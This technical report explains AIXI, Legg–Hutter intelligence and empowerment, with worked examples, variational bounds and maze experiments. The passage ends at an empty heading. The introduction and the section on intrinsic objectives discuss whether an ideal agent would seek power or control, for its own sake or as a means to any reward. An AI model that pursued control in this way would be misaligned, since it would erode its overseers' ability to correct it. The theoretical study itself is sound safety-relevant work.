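# Empowerment and universal intelligence: whether an ideal agent seeks control, and what follows for safety

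## Universal agents, reward and intrinsic objectives

Universal artificial intelligence is the branch of AI theory that studies ideal agents with unlimited computing power that start out knowing almost nothing about their environment. Its central model is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI learns how its environment works and takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Nobody can build it, but theorists use it as a stand-in for a very capable goal-driven system, as in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026).

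Empowerment comes from a different line of research, on what might drive an agent without external reward. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what the agent later observes. A prisoner in a locked cell has less empowerment than the person with the keys.

Comparing empowerment with universal intelligence raises the questions of whether an ideal agent would seek control for its own sake, and whether an agent that seeks only control would be generally intelligent. The first question matters for safety because an agent that seeks control as a means has a reason to stop once it has enough for its goal, while an agent that seeks control for its own sake does not. The answers to both questions depend heavily on definitions.

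### Agents, environments and value

An agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent chooses an action *a*, and the environment returns a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history *h* is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives the probability of each action after any history. An environment, written ν or μ, gives the probability of each percept after any history and action. The setup doesn't guarantee that situations recur, that the agent sees the environment's full state, or that it can recover from mistakes.

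Shane Legg and Hutter's example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) is a game in which the house tosses two coins each round. The player guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. If they might be biased, a good policy has to use earlier tosses, which is why policies take the whole history as input.

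The value of a policy in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\gamma)(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots)\big],$$

where the factor 1 − γ merely rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that lies ten steps ahead counts as about 0.42 before rescaling, and rewards much more than 20 steps away hardly matter. The discount can decide which of two agents is better. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 at every step with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the explorer trails by 36 to 90. It draws level at step 640 (a sum that anyone can check) and stays ahead from then on.

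### Learning which environment is the true one

The agent does not know its environment in advance. A Bayesian agent therefore keeps a list of candidates, gives each a weight $w_\nu$ that expresses its current belief, and predicts with the weighted average. That average is the mixture environment ξ:

$$\xi(e \mid h,a) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e \mid h,a).$$

When a percept arrives, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by ν(e)/ξ(e). Candidates that assigned the percept a higher probability than the weighted average gain weight, and those that assigned it a lower probability lose weight. If a candidate assigned the percept zero probability, its weight becomes zero permanently. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) uses this rule in a software version of these agents.

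Suppose a slot machine is either generous, paying 1 on 90% of pulls, or stingy, paying 1 on 30%. The agent starts undecided between the two, wins on the first pull and loses on the second.

| Evidence so far | Weight of "generous" | Weight of "stingy" | Chance under ξ that the next pull pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| One win | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One win, one loss | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

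The middle row comes from 0.5 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.75, and the last from 0.75 × 0.1/0.25 = 0.30.

The agent now also has a safe button that always pays 0.5, whichever machine it faces. With one round left after the win and the loss, it should press the button, since a pull is worth only 0.48. With two rounds left and no discounting, it should pull first, but only because the result helps it choose its next action. If the pull pays, the chance of another win rises to about 0.64 and the agent pulls again. If it fails, the agent presses the button. The expected total is 0.48 + 0.48 × 0.6375 + 0.52 × 0.5 ≈ 1.05, against 1.00 for pressing the button twice.

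So an agent that cares only about reward will explore when it expects exploring to increase its reward, even if it doesn't value novelty for its own sake. But it may not explore enough. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) lists whether AIXI needs extra reward for curiosity as an open question.

### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

AIXI is this same agent with the longest list anyone could program. Its candidates are all computable environments, and its starting weights follow the Solomonoff prior, named after Ray Solomonoff, who devised it in the 1960s for predicting sequences:

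$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Here K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed universal computer. This computer is called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 20 bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one with a complexity of 10 bits. Every computable environment starts with a weight above zero, which matters because updating multiplies the weights, and a weight of zero would stay at zero.

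The preference for short programs lets an agent choose between rules that fit the data equally well. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which fits both the rule 2k and the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48. The first predicts that the next number is 10, and the second predicts 58. Only a prior that favours simplicity explains why almost everyone answers 10.

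AIXI then follows one rule. After history *h* it takes

$$a = \arg\max_{a} Q^{*}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where Q* is the expected discounted reward, under ξ, of taking action *a* now and acting as well as possible ever after. Working it out means repeating the slot-machine calculation on a vastly larger tree: take the best action at each of the agent's turns, average over percepts at each of the environment's turns, and carry the results back to the present. Nothing in the rule mentions control, options or curiosity. If AIXI seeks any of these, that has to follow from the reward and the beliefs.

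### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a number for what they call "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected reward of policy π in environment μ, and the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight. The score Υ (upsilon) is the sum of these weighted rewards over E, the set of all computable environments. The formula has no separate symbol for goals because each environment's rewards define its goal. The original version caps the total reward in every environment at 1, which removes the need for a discount. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, since chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that tabulates which actions earned reward after which observations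 scores higher, because it can find a little structure in almost any environment.

AIXI gets the top score, and the reason takes one line of algebra. A weighted sum of values is the value in the weighted mixture:

$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu} = V^{\pi}_{\xi}.$$

In the slot machine example, pulling every time earns 0.9 per round on the generous machine and 0.3 on the stingy one. With equal weights, that averages to 0.6, which is also the chance of a win under ξ at the start. This illustrates the point in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) that a policy's intelligence corresponds to its value in the universal mixture. AIXI is by construction the policy with the highest value in that mixture, so *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes it as winning "per definition". Legg and Hutter openly say that they derived the intelligence measure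 from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations.

"AIXI is the most intelligent agent" is therefore closer to a convention than to a discovery. It also holds only if AIXI and the measure share the same reference machine, a condition stated in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). With an unlucky choice of machine, AIXI can behave badly indefinitely. Even the agent with the best average performance can fail in some environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each; "yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but the thirteenth yes gets the player shot. Legg and Hutter still count it as the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

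The first obstacle to computing any of this is K. Confirming that a program is the shortest one requires knowing what every shorter program eventually outputs, but because of the halting problem, no general procedure can tell whether those programs will ever stop. Even if K were known, the tree of possible futures would be far too large to search.

A target is limit computable if a program can keep improving its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. This condition is weaker than ordinary computability, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI in its standard form fails even this. One reason is that it is hard to establish that two actions are exactly equally good. The other is that the usual definition of value over an infinite future conditions on surviving forever. An agent that accepts actions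 within a small margin ε of the best, and uses a recursive definition of value, is limit computable. Working programs approximate AIXI much more coarsely. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play noughts and crosses and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### Measuring beliefs and control in bits

Two quantities from information theory connect all this to empowerment. The KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution *p* is from another, *q*:

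$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence between *p* and *q* is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Suppose a coin has two heads but a gambler believes it is fair. Then *p* gives heads probability 1, *q* gives it 1/2, and the divergence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If instead the coin is fair and the gambler is certain of heads, the divergence is infinite, because *q* gives tails probability 0 when its actual probability is 1/2. The order of the arguments therefore matters, and swapping them can change the meaning of an expression that contains a KL divergence.

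Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}\right].$$

A friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result. If the friend is always truthful, the report carries 1 bit about the coin. If the friend errs one time in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits, and if the friend answers at random, it carries none. If the coin has two heads, even a truthful report carries zero bits, because there was no uncertainty to remove.

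Mutual information becomes a measure of influence when the agent's action replaces the coin and its later observation replaces the report. It is high when the agent could have taken various actions and the observation shows which one it took. Empowerment is the largest value that this mutual information can reach. As with the two-headed coin, an agent that is certain to take one particular action has zero mutual information between its action and its observation, however powerful that action may be.

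### External reward and intrinsic objectives

In the definitions up to the Legg–Hutter score, the environment or its designer determines the reward, which the agent receives as part of its percept. An intrinsic objective is a quantity that the agent computes from its own beliefs, actions and observations. The formal change is small. Aslanides, following the theorist Laurent Orseau, describes a "utility agent" in which some function *u* of the history replaces the reward in the value function. The ordinary agent is the special case where *u* is the reward. If *u* is instead the amount by which each percept reduces the agent's uncertainty about its environment, the result is a knowledge-seeking agent, which needs no reward.

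Knowledge-seeking and reward-seeking agents can be hard to tell apart. At the slot machine, the knowledge-seeking agent always pulls, since it learns nothing from the safe button. With two rounds left after one win and one loss, the reward-seeking agent pulls too. If that pull wins, both pull again. They act differently only if it loses, because the reward-seeking agent then takes the certain 0.5 in the final round. An observer who saw only the earlier of these two rounds could not tell which objective an agent had. It is similarly hard to infer an agent's objective from the control it seeks, because keys, money and allies are useful for nearly any goal.

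Theorists have mostly explained AIXI's interest in control by its pursuit of reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats the standard argument that AIXI's drive to maximise returns would arguably lead it to seek power as a means, whatever rewards its creators chose. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that AIXI also maximises a form of empowerment, which would give its power-seeking an intrinsic source as well. The converse, that maximising empowerment makes an agent generally intelligent, needs its own proof.

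## How empowerment is defined and calculated

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 at the University of Hertfordshire. They wanted a quantity that any organism could use to decide which situations to prefer, so that nobody would have to design a separate goal for each species and task. A bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with a higher rank in its group, and a person with more money in the bank. They say in *Empowerment* (2005) that all three advantages give the organism more options.

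Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment using channel capacity, a concept from communication theory. The capacity of a telephone line, for example, is the largest amount of information that the received signal can carry about the transmitted one. For empowerment, the agent's actions are the transmitted signal and its observations are the received one. Channel capacity works better than a count of the available actions because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results.

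### The definition

Suppose that an agent in state *s* can carry out any sequence **a** of *n* actions and then makes an observation *o*. Its *n*-step empowerment in that state is

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{\omega}\, I(\mathbf{A}; O \mid s).$$

Here ω(**a** | *s*) is the source distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible action sequence. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any source distribution achieves.

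Because of this maximisation, empowerment measures what an agent could do. Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action and on how the world turns actions into observations. Taking the maximum over ω removes the first dependence, so only the properties of the world and the agent's body matter. The companion paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) describes empowerment as "how much the agent could do in principle", which generally differs from the change the agent actually causes. For example, a driver who leaves the car in the garage all week still has the empowerment that comes with owning it.

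The source distribution is therefore hypothetical. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies a version of empowerment to people working alongside robots, calls the maximising distribution "a device for scoring the state". This distribution does not predict what the person will do.

The definition also assumes that the agent sets its actions freely. People who carry umbrellas see more rain than people who don't, so umbrellas and rain share mutual information, but carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), excludes such cases by using the probability of each outcome when someone intervenes to fix the action, as in a controlled experiment.

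### Worked examples

The easiest case is a deterministic world, where every action sequence leads to exactly one outcome. As a reduction in uncertainty, mutual information is the difference between two terms:

$$I(\mathbf{A};O) = H(O) - H(O \mid \mathbf{A}),$$

where *H*(*O*) is the entropy of the outcome, or its uncertainty in bits, and *H*(*O* | **A**) is what remains of it once the actions are known. In a deterministic world nothing remains, so the last term is zero. The first term is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. With *N* distinguishable outcomes, empowerment is log₂ *N* bits. An agent that can reach two outcomes has 1 bit, and one that can reach eight has 3 bits.

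Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent on an infinite square grid that can step in four directions or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits. It has 3,125 possible action sequences, but most end in the same cells as others and so don't increase its empowerment.

Suppose an agent has two buttons, one to turn a lamp on and one to turn it off, and faulty wiring reverses the effect one time in ten. The best source distribution gives each button a probability of one half. The lamp is then equally likely to end up on or off, so *H*(*O*) is 1 bit. Once the button is known, the lamp has a 90% chance of ending up in the intended state and a 10% chance of ending up in the other, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The agent's empowerment is therefore about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

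If the agent presses "on" 90% of the time, the mutual information between its presses and the lamp is only 0.21 bits, and if it always presses "on", the mutual information is zero. Its empowerment is 0.53 bits in both cases, because the buttons would work equally well if it chose to use them differently. If the wiring reversed the effect every time, empowerment would rise to 1 bit, because the agent could still control the lamp perfectly by pressing the opposite button. If the wiring reversed the effect half the time, empowerment would be zero.

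Empowerment is also zero when actions have no visible effect. An agent with a hundred different actions that all produce the same observation has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment.

The importance of the outcomes does not affect any of these calculations. A switch for a bedside lamp and a switch for a city's power supply both provide 1 bit if the agent can observe only "on" and "off". Even a correct calculation may therefore not measure what people mean by power.

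### What the agent can observe and what it believes

Empowerment measures only the influence that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box that the agent could push on the endless grid. When the agent could sense only its own position, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. When it could also sense the box's position, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, even though its physical influence was unchanged, because it could now distinguish paths that ended in the same cell but left the box in different places. Comparing the empowerment of two systems therefore requires calculations that use comparable sensors.

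An agent's empowerment can also depend on what it knows about its state. For example, a building might have an "on" and an "off" button for the lamp in every room, with the labels swapped in half the rooms. An agent that knows which kind of room it is in has 1 bit of empowerment. If it doesn't know, each button seems equally likely to turn the lamp on or off, so a calculation based on its beliefs gives zero for a single press. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that knowing more about the state never lowers average empowerment.

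*Active Inference* (2026) makes a related distinction between objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities of outcomes, and subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. Either can be larger than the other. For example, an agent that believes a dead switch works has 1 bit of subjective empowerment and no objective empowerment. Universal agents calculate with the mixture environment ξ, so they can compute only subjective empowerment.

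### Exact calculation in a small world

In a world with few actions and outcomes, an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published in 1972 finds the best source distribution. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability and calculates how often each outcome would occur overall. It then computes the KL divergence of each sequence's outcome distribution from this overall distribution. The divergence is high when a sequence has distinctive results. The algorithm multiplies each sequence's probability by 2 to the power of its divergence, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats the process with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

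A robot with a wall on its left can try to move left, stay put or move right. Trying to move left and staying put both leave it where it is. If each action has a probability of 1/3, the robot stays in place 2/3 of the time and moves right 1/3 of the time. The divergence is log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 bits for "left" and "stay", and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits for "right". Multiplying the three probabilities by 1.5, 1.5 and 3 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The two outcomes are now equally likely and every divergence is exactly 1 bit, so another round would change nothing. The robot's empowerment is 1 bit, which agrees with log₂ 2 for two reachable outcomes.

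This method quickly becomes impractical. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, but about 95 trillion sequences of twenty. The number of states can be even larger. If the agent observes a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, a number with 121 digits. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) states that the computation grows in proportion to the number of action sequences times the square of the number of states. The algorithm also needs the probability of every outcome after every sequence, which an agent in an unfamiliar world does not have.

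In a continuous world, a sensor with infinite precision could distinguish infinitely many outcomes, which would make empowerment infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensor to avoid this, and approximates the world's response to actions as linear. A standard formula called water-filling then divides a limited amount of action strength among the directions in which the agent can push the world, giving more to those where its influence is strongest relative to the noise. The result is exact for the linear approximation, but its accuracy for the world itself depends on how good that approximation is.

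### The variational bound

Mohamed and Rezende avoid both obstacles by using a model, which they call a decoder and write as *q*(**a** | *o*, *s*), that predicts the actions from their outcome. If the decoder can usually identify which actions the agent took, those actions must have had distinguishable effects. They quantify this idea with a bound from earlier work by David Barber and Felix Agakov.

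It starts from the earlier formula for mutual information, now applied to actions and observations:

$$I(\mathbf{A};O \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(\mathbf{a} \mid o,s)}{\omega(\mathbf{a} \mid s)}\right].$$

The numerator is the true posterior, meaning the correct probability that the agent took actions **a**, given that it started in *s* and observed *o*. This posterior is usually unknown. Multiplying and dividing by the decoder inside the logarithm splits the expression into two terms:

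$$I(\mathbf{A};O \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(\mathbf{a} \mid o,s)}{\omega(\mathbf{a} \mid s)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid o,s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid o,s)\big)\Big].$$

Nothing in the first term is out of the agent's reach. It can sample actions from ω, observe what happens and look up the probability that the decoder gave to the actions it really took. Calling this first term *J* and rearranging gives the variational bound:

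$$J_{\omega,q}(s) = I(\mathbf{A};O \mid s) - \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid o,s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid o,s)\big)\Big].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so *J* cannot exceed the mutual information. The two are equal when the decoder matches the true posterior. In this report, an agent's variational empowerment is the highest value of *J* it can reach with the decoders and source distributions available to it.

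The faulty lamp shows how much the bound depends on the decoder. Under the source distribution, the agent presses each button half the time, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. When the lamp comes on, the correct probability that the agent pressed "on" is 0.9. The table gives the bound for decoders that assign other probabilities to the button that matches the lamp.

| Decoder's probability for the matching button | Variational bound (bits) | Gap to the mutual information (bits) |
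|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignores the lamp) | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.9999 | −0.33 | 0.86 |

An overconfident decoder can push the bound below zero, even though mutual information is never negative. The agent has the same control over the lamp in every row, so a low bound may mean either that the agent has little influence or that it models its influence poorly. Likewise, an increase in the bound during training may come entirely from a better decoder.

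Mohamed and Rezende use neural networks for the decoder and the source distribution and train them in turn. The decoder learns from recorded examples of actions and outcomes, and the source distribution then shifts towards the actions that the decoder identifies most reliably. For the robot beside the wall, a correct decoder identifies "right" with certainty but assigns equal probability to "left" and "stay" when either one was taken. In its simplest form, the update then makes "right" twice as probable as each of the other two actions, which matches the result of the exact algorithm. With a bad decoder, the update favours actions that the decoder happens to recognise over actions that have different effects.

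To test the approximation, Mohamed and Rezende computed empowerment at every location in several small worlds of up to 400 states, both exactly and from images with the variational method. In a world of two connected rooms, the correlation between the two sets of values was 1.00 and R² was 0.90. The highest values also appeared in the same places, which is what matters to an agent choosing where to go. These worlds had no moving objects, though. The method is meant for larger, changing worlds, where nobody could compute the exact values for comparison.

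### Three different things to maximise

Saying that an agent "maximises empowerment" can mean maximising over decoders, over source distributions or over the states the agent visits.

Suppose the agent is in the room with the faulty lamp. The room next door has a lamp with four reliable buttons, each for a different colour. The calculation starts from a source distribution in which the agent presses "on" 90% of the time and a decoder that gives "on" a probability of 90% whatever the lamp does. Three improvements follow in sequence.

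| What improves | Bits before | Bits after | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decoder | 0.00 | 0.21 | The accuracy of the estimate |
| The source distribution, with a decoder to match | 0.21 | 0.53 | The hypothetical actions in the calculation |
| The state, when the agent walks next door | 0.53 | 2.00 | The agent's real situation |

Improving the decoder tightens the bound until it equals the mutual information. Improving the source distribution raises the mutual information until it equals the capacity, which is the empowerment of the current state. Through these steps the agent learns how much control it has without gaining any, and it may not have moved. The maximisation changes the agent's behaviour only when it acts to reach a state with higher empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues add that an agent can also raise its empowerment by changing its own sensors and actuators, which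 alters its real situation just as moving does.

To choose the agent's real actions, Mohamed and Rezende treat the empowerment of each state as a reward and pass it to an ordinary planning method. Their experiments use the simplest such method, in which the agent takes the action that leads to the highest expected empowerment one step later. They write that the source distribution "is not what is used by the agent for acting", but they also list it as a possible policy, though its behaviour varies a lot between runs.

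Suppose an agent can reach eight places within its horizon, and one of them is a pit with no way out. In a deterministic world, the best source distribution leads to all eight equally often, because that makes the outcomes most informative. An agent that used this distribution as its policy would end up in the pit one time in eight. An agent that seeks states with high empowerment would avoid the pit, because its empowerment there would be zero.

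A proof that an agent maximises a quantity with the form of *J* therefore does not by itself show that the agent seeks control, because it could be improving its predictions of its own actions. Hayashi and Takahashi's argument about AIXI uses a variational quantity of this kind, so it is essential to ask what varies in the maximisation and what stays fixed.

### Skills and goals in place of action sequences

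A fixed sequence of actions becomes unwieldy over a long horizon and cannot adapt to unexpected events. Many later methods replace the sequence with a code *z* that the policy receives as an extra input. The policy π(*a* | *s*, *z*) follows the code for many steps while responding to what the agent observes, and the decoder predicts the code from the states the agent visits.

*Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) shows that many of these methods maximise the same bound and differ mainly in what *z* stands for. Mohamed and Rezende's original method has no code, and its decoder predicts the actions themselves. In skill-discovery methods, such as that of Karol Gregor and colleagues (2016), the code stands for a skill. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues (2018), uses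 a small set of numbered skills. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to reach any target state it is given, the code is that state.

In all these cases the bound has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z)\big],$$

where *s* is now a state that the agent visits while following the code. Training alternates between two steps. The decoder learns to recognise the code from the state, and the policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the expression in brackets as its reward. If there are eight equally likely skills and the decoder always recognises the right one, the reward is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

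These methods differ from the original definition in ways that affect what one can conclude from them. The training procedure that Choi and colleagues describe does not adjust *p*(*z*), the probability of each code. With eight equally likely skills, the result can never exceed 3 bits, even if the agent could reach a thousand different states and had an empowerment of nearly 10 bits. The agent also actually carries out its skills during training, so the search for distinguishable actions is no longer separate from the choice of behaviour. The reward is high whenever the decoder can distinguish the skills, even if they lead to places with low empowerment, so falling into the pit would count as a good skill because it is easy to recognise.

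For goal-reaching, Choi and colleagues start with a fixed decoder, a bell curve centred on the state the agent has reached. The probability it assigns to a target falls with the target's squared distance from that state. Maximising the bound with this decoder is the same as minimising that squared distance, so the choice of decoder builds in a standard objective from goal-conditioned learning. The bound is usually very loose, but the reward function stays the same throughout training, which makes learning stable.

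The decoder then learned the width of the bell curve in each dimension. In a two-dimensional simulation, random gusts made an object hard to control in one dimension. The learned width was 0.37 in the calm dimension and 1.65 in the gusty one. The widths therefore reflected which dimension the agent could control, and errors in that dimension counted for more. In a ten-dimensional version, the agent reached its targets in the controllable dimension faster than with a fixed width.

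### Empowerment during continuing interaction

The original definition of empowerment assumes an open loop, in which the agent fixes its whole action sequence in advance. If the agent could react to its observations, mutual information would not measure only the agent's influence on them, because it is symmetric and would also count their influence on the agent's actions. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin at every step and the agent's next action copies the result. The actions and the tosses share mutual information, although the agent has no influence on the tosses.

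In a doctoral thesis of 2011, Philippe Capdepuy proposed using directed information, a quantity that the information theorist James Massey had introduced in 1990:

$$I(A_{1:n} \rightarrow O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}; O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

At each step, directed information from actions to observations counts only what the actions so far reveal about the new observation beyond what earlier observations already revealed. For the agent that copies coins, this amount is zero at every step, because all the mutual information flows from the coins to the agent.

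Feedback can also give an agent more control. In the building where half the rooms have swapped buttons, an agent may not know which kind of room it is in. If it must then choose two presses in advance, it cannot influence whether the lamp ends up on or off. If it can watch the lamp after the first press, it learns how the buttons work and can use the second press to leave the lamp on or off as it likes.

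Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, extend directed information to any stretch of a continuing interaction. Their definition takes the actions from step *a* to step *b* and the observations from step *c* to step *d*:

$$\mathfrak{E}(\Lambda, e) = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} I(A_{a:b} \rightarrow O_{c:d}).$$

Here *e* is the environment and Λ is a set of agents, where each agent λ is a policy. As in universal AI, *e* may depend on the entire history. If Λ contains every possible agent, the result is potential influence. If Λ contains a single agent, there is nothing to maximise over, and the result is that agent's actual influence. For the faulty lamp and a single press, the set of all agents gives 0.53 bits, while the set containing only an agent that always presses "on" gives zero. A claim about "the empowerment of an agent" can therefore refer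 to either potential or actual influence.

Abel and colleagues state that their definition reduces to that of Klyubin and colleagues when Λ contains only open-loop agents. This is true if the older definition counts the whole sequence of observations, but not if it counts only the final one. For example, an agent with a reliable lamp presses a button twice and sees the lamp after each press. The final observation reveals only the second press, which gives 1 bit, whereas the two observations together reveal both presses, which gives 2 bits. The new definition also gives 2 bits. Klyubin and colleagues usually count only the final observation, but they explicitly allow the whole sequence as an alternative, and the proof by Abel and colleagues recovers that version.

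Their main results concern plasticity, which measures influence in the opposite direction, from observations to actions. When one agent interacts with one environment, the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity, and vice versa. This follows from the symmetry of the setup, in which each side produces symbols in response to the other's. They also prove that the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same stretch of time cannot exceed the number of bits that either the actions or the observations could carry in that stretch. If an agent's empowerment reaches this limit, its observations have no influence on its actions during that time.

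They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. The lever's control over the light increases from room to room until it is complete at the other end. A mouse there can set the light as it likes but learns nothing about the random process that drives the other lights. The limit applies only within the same stretch of time, so an agent can learn first and use its control later.

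Plasticity is an imperfect measure of learning. In a deterministic environment, an agent's plasticity is always zero because its own actions determine everything it will observe. Even an agent that learns its way around an unfamiliar but unchanging maze would have zero plasticity. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the influence of observations on the agent's beliefs or memory instead.

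## What agents that maximise empowerment do

In most experiments, an agent that maximises empowerment follows the same one-step rule as in Mohamed and Rezende's tests. It takes the action *a* with the highest expected empowerment, averaged over the possible next states *s′*:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\mathfrak{E}(s').$$

The horizon is the number of steps, *n*, in the empowerment calculation. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* explains that an agent that maximises empowerment in a deterministic, fully observed world heads for the state from which it can reach the most other states within the horizon. Experimenters usually give the agent a correct model of the world, so the results show what such an agent prefers but little about how it would learn.

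### Mazes and boxes

In their first test, Klyubin and colleagues used a maze of 10 by 10 cells. The agent could step in four directions or stay put, and it sensed only its own position. With a horizon of five steps, empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the most cramped cells to 5.52 bits in the best ones, or from 11 to 46 reachable cells. The best cells also tended to have the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze, even though the calculation covered only five steps. An agent that follows these values therefore leaves dead ends and moves towards well-connected places. It stops at the first local peak in empowerment it reaches, because it can stay put.

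Tom Anthony and colleagues found a similar link between empowerment and central position in 2008, both in a world with a box and in random networks. The link fails when something important lies beyond the agent's horizon. If an agent has a horizon of five steps and is six steps from a box it could push, it values its surroundings as if the box did not exist.

The agent is drawn to a box that it can both push and see, because its empowerment is higher near the box. A box that it can push but not see doesn't affect its behaviour. The agent avoids a box that it can't push, whether or not it can see it, because the box blocks some of its paths.

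### How the horizon changes the preferred cell

The map below is small enough to check by hand. X is a crossing with three dead ends (D), and a corridor of nine cells leads away from it. The agent can step to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is, and it senses its position.

```
  D
D X 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9
  D
```

| Horizon | Reachable from X | Reachable from cell 4 | Reachable from cell 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
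| 1 step | 5 cells (2.32 bits) | 3 cells (1.58 bits) | 2 cells (1.00 bit) |
| 5 steps | 9 cells (3.17 bits) | 13 cells (3.70 bits) | 6 cells (2.58 bits) |
| 10 steps | 13 cells (3.70 bits) | 13 cells (3.70 bits) | 13 cells (3.70 bits) |

With a one-step horizon, the crossing (X) has the highest empowerment, but with a five-step horizon the highest is at cell 4, from which the agent can reach every cell. The longer horizon also makes the best cell easier to find. Five-step empowerment rises steadily towards cell 4 from both ends, so the agent gets there from any starting point. An agent with a one-step horizon in the middle of the corridor finds the same value on both sides, so it has no reason to head for the crossing.

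Looking too far ahead leaves the agent with no preference. From ten steps on, every cell has the same value, and the same happens in the 10 by 10 maze at 100 steps. It also happens if the agent remembers every action it took, because each action sequence then counts as a separate outcome wherever it starts. Salge, Glackin and Polani's introduction to empowerment calls this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so powerful that they needed limited human champions to do anything meaningful. Empowerment can guide an agent only if there are limits on what the agent can do and sense.

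### How sensors reverse a preference

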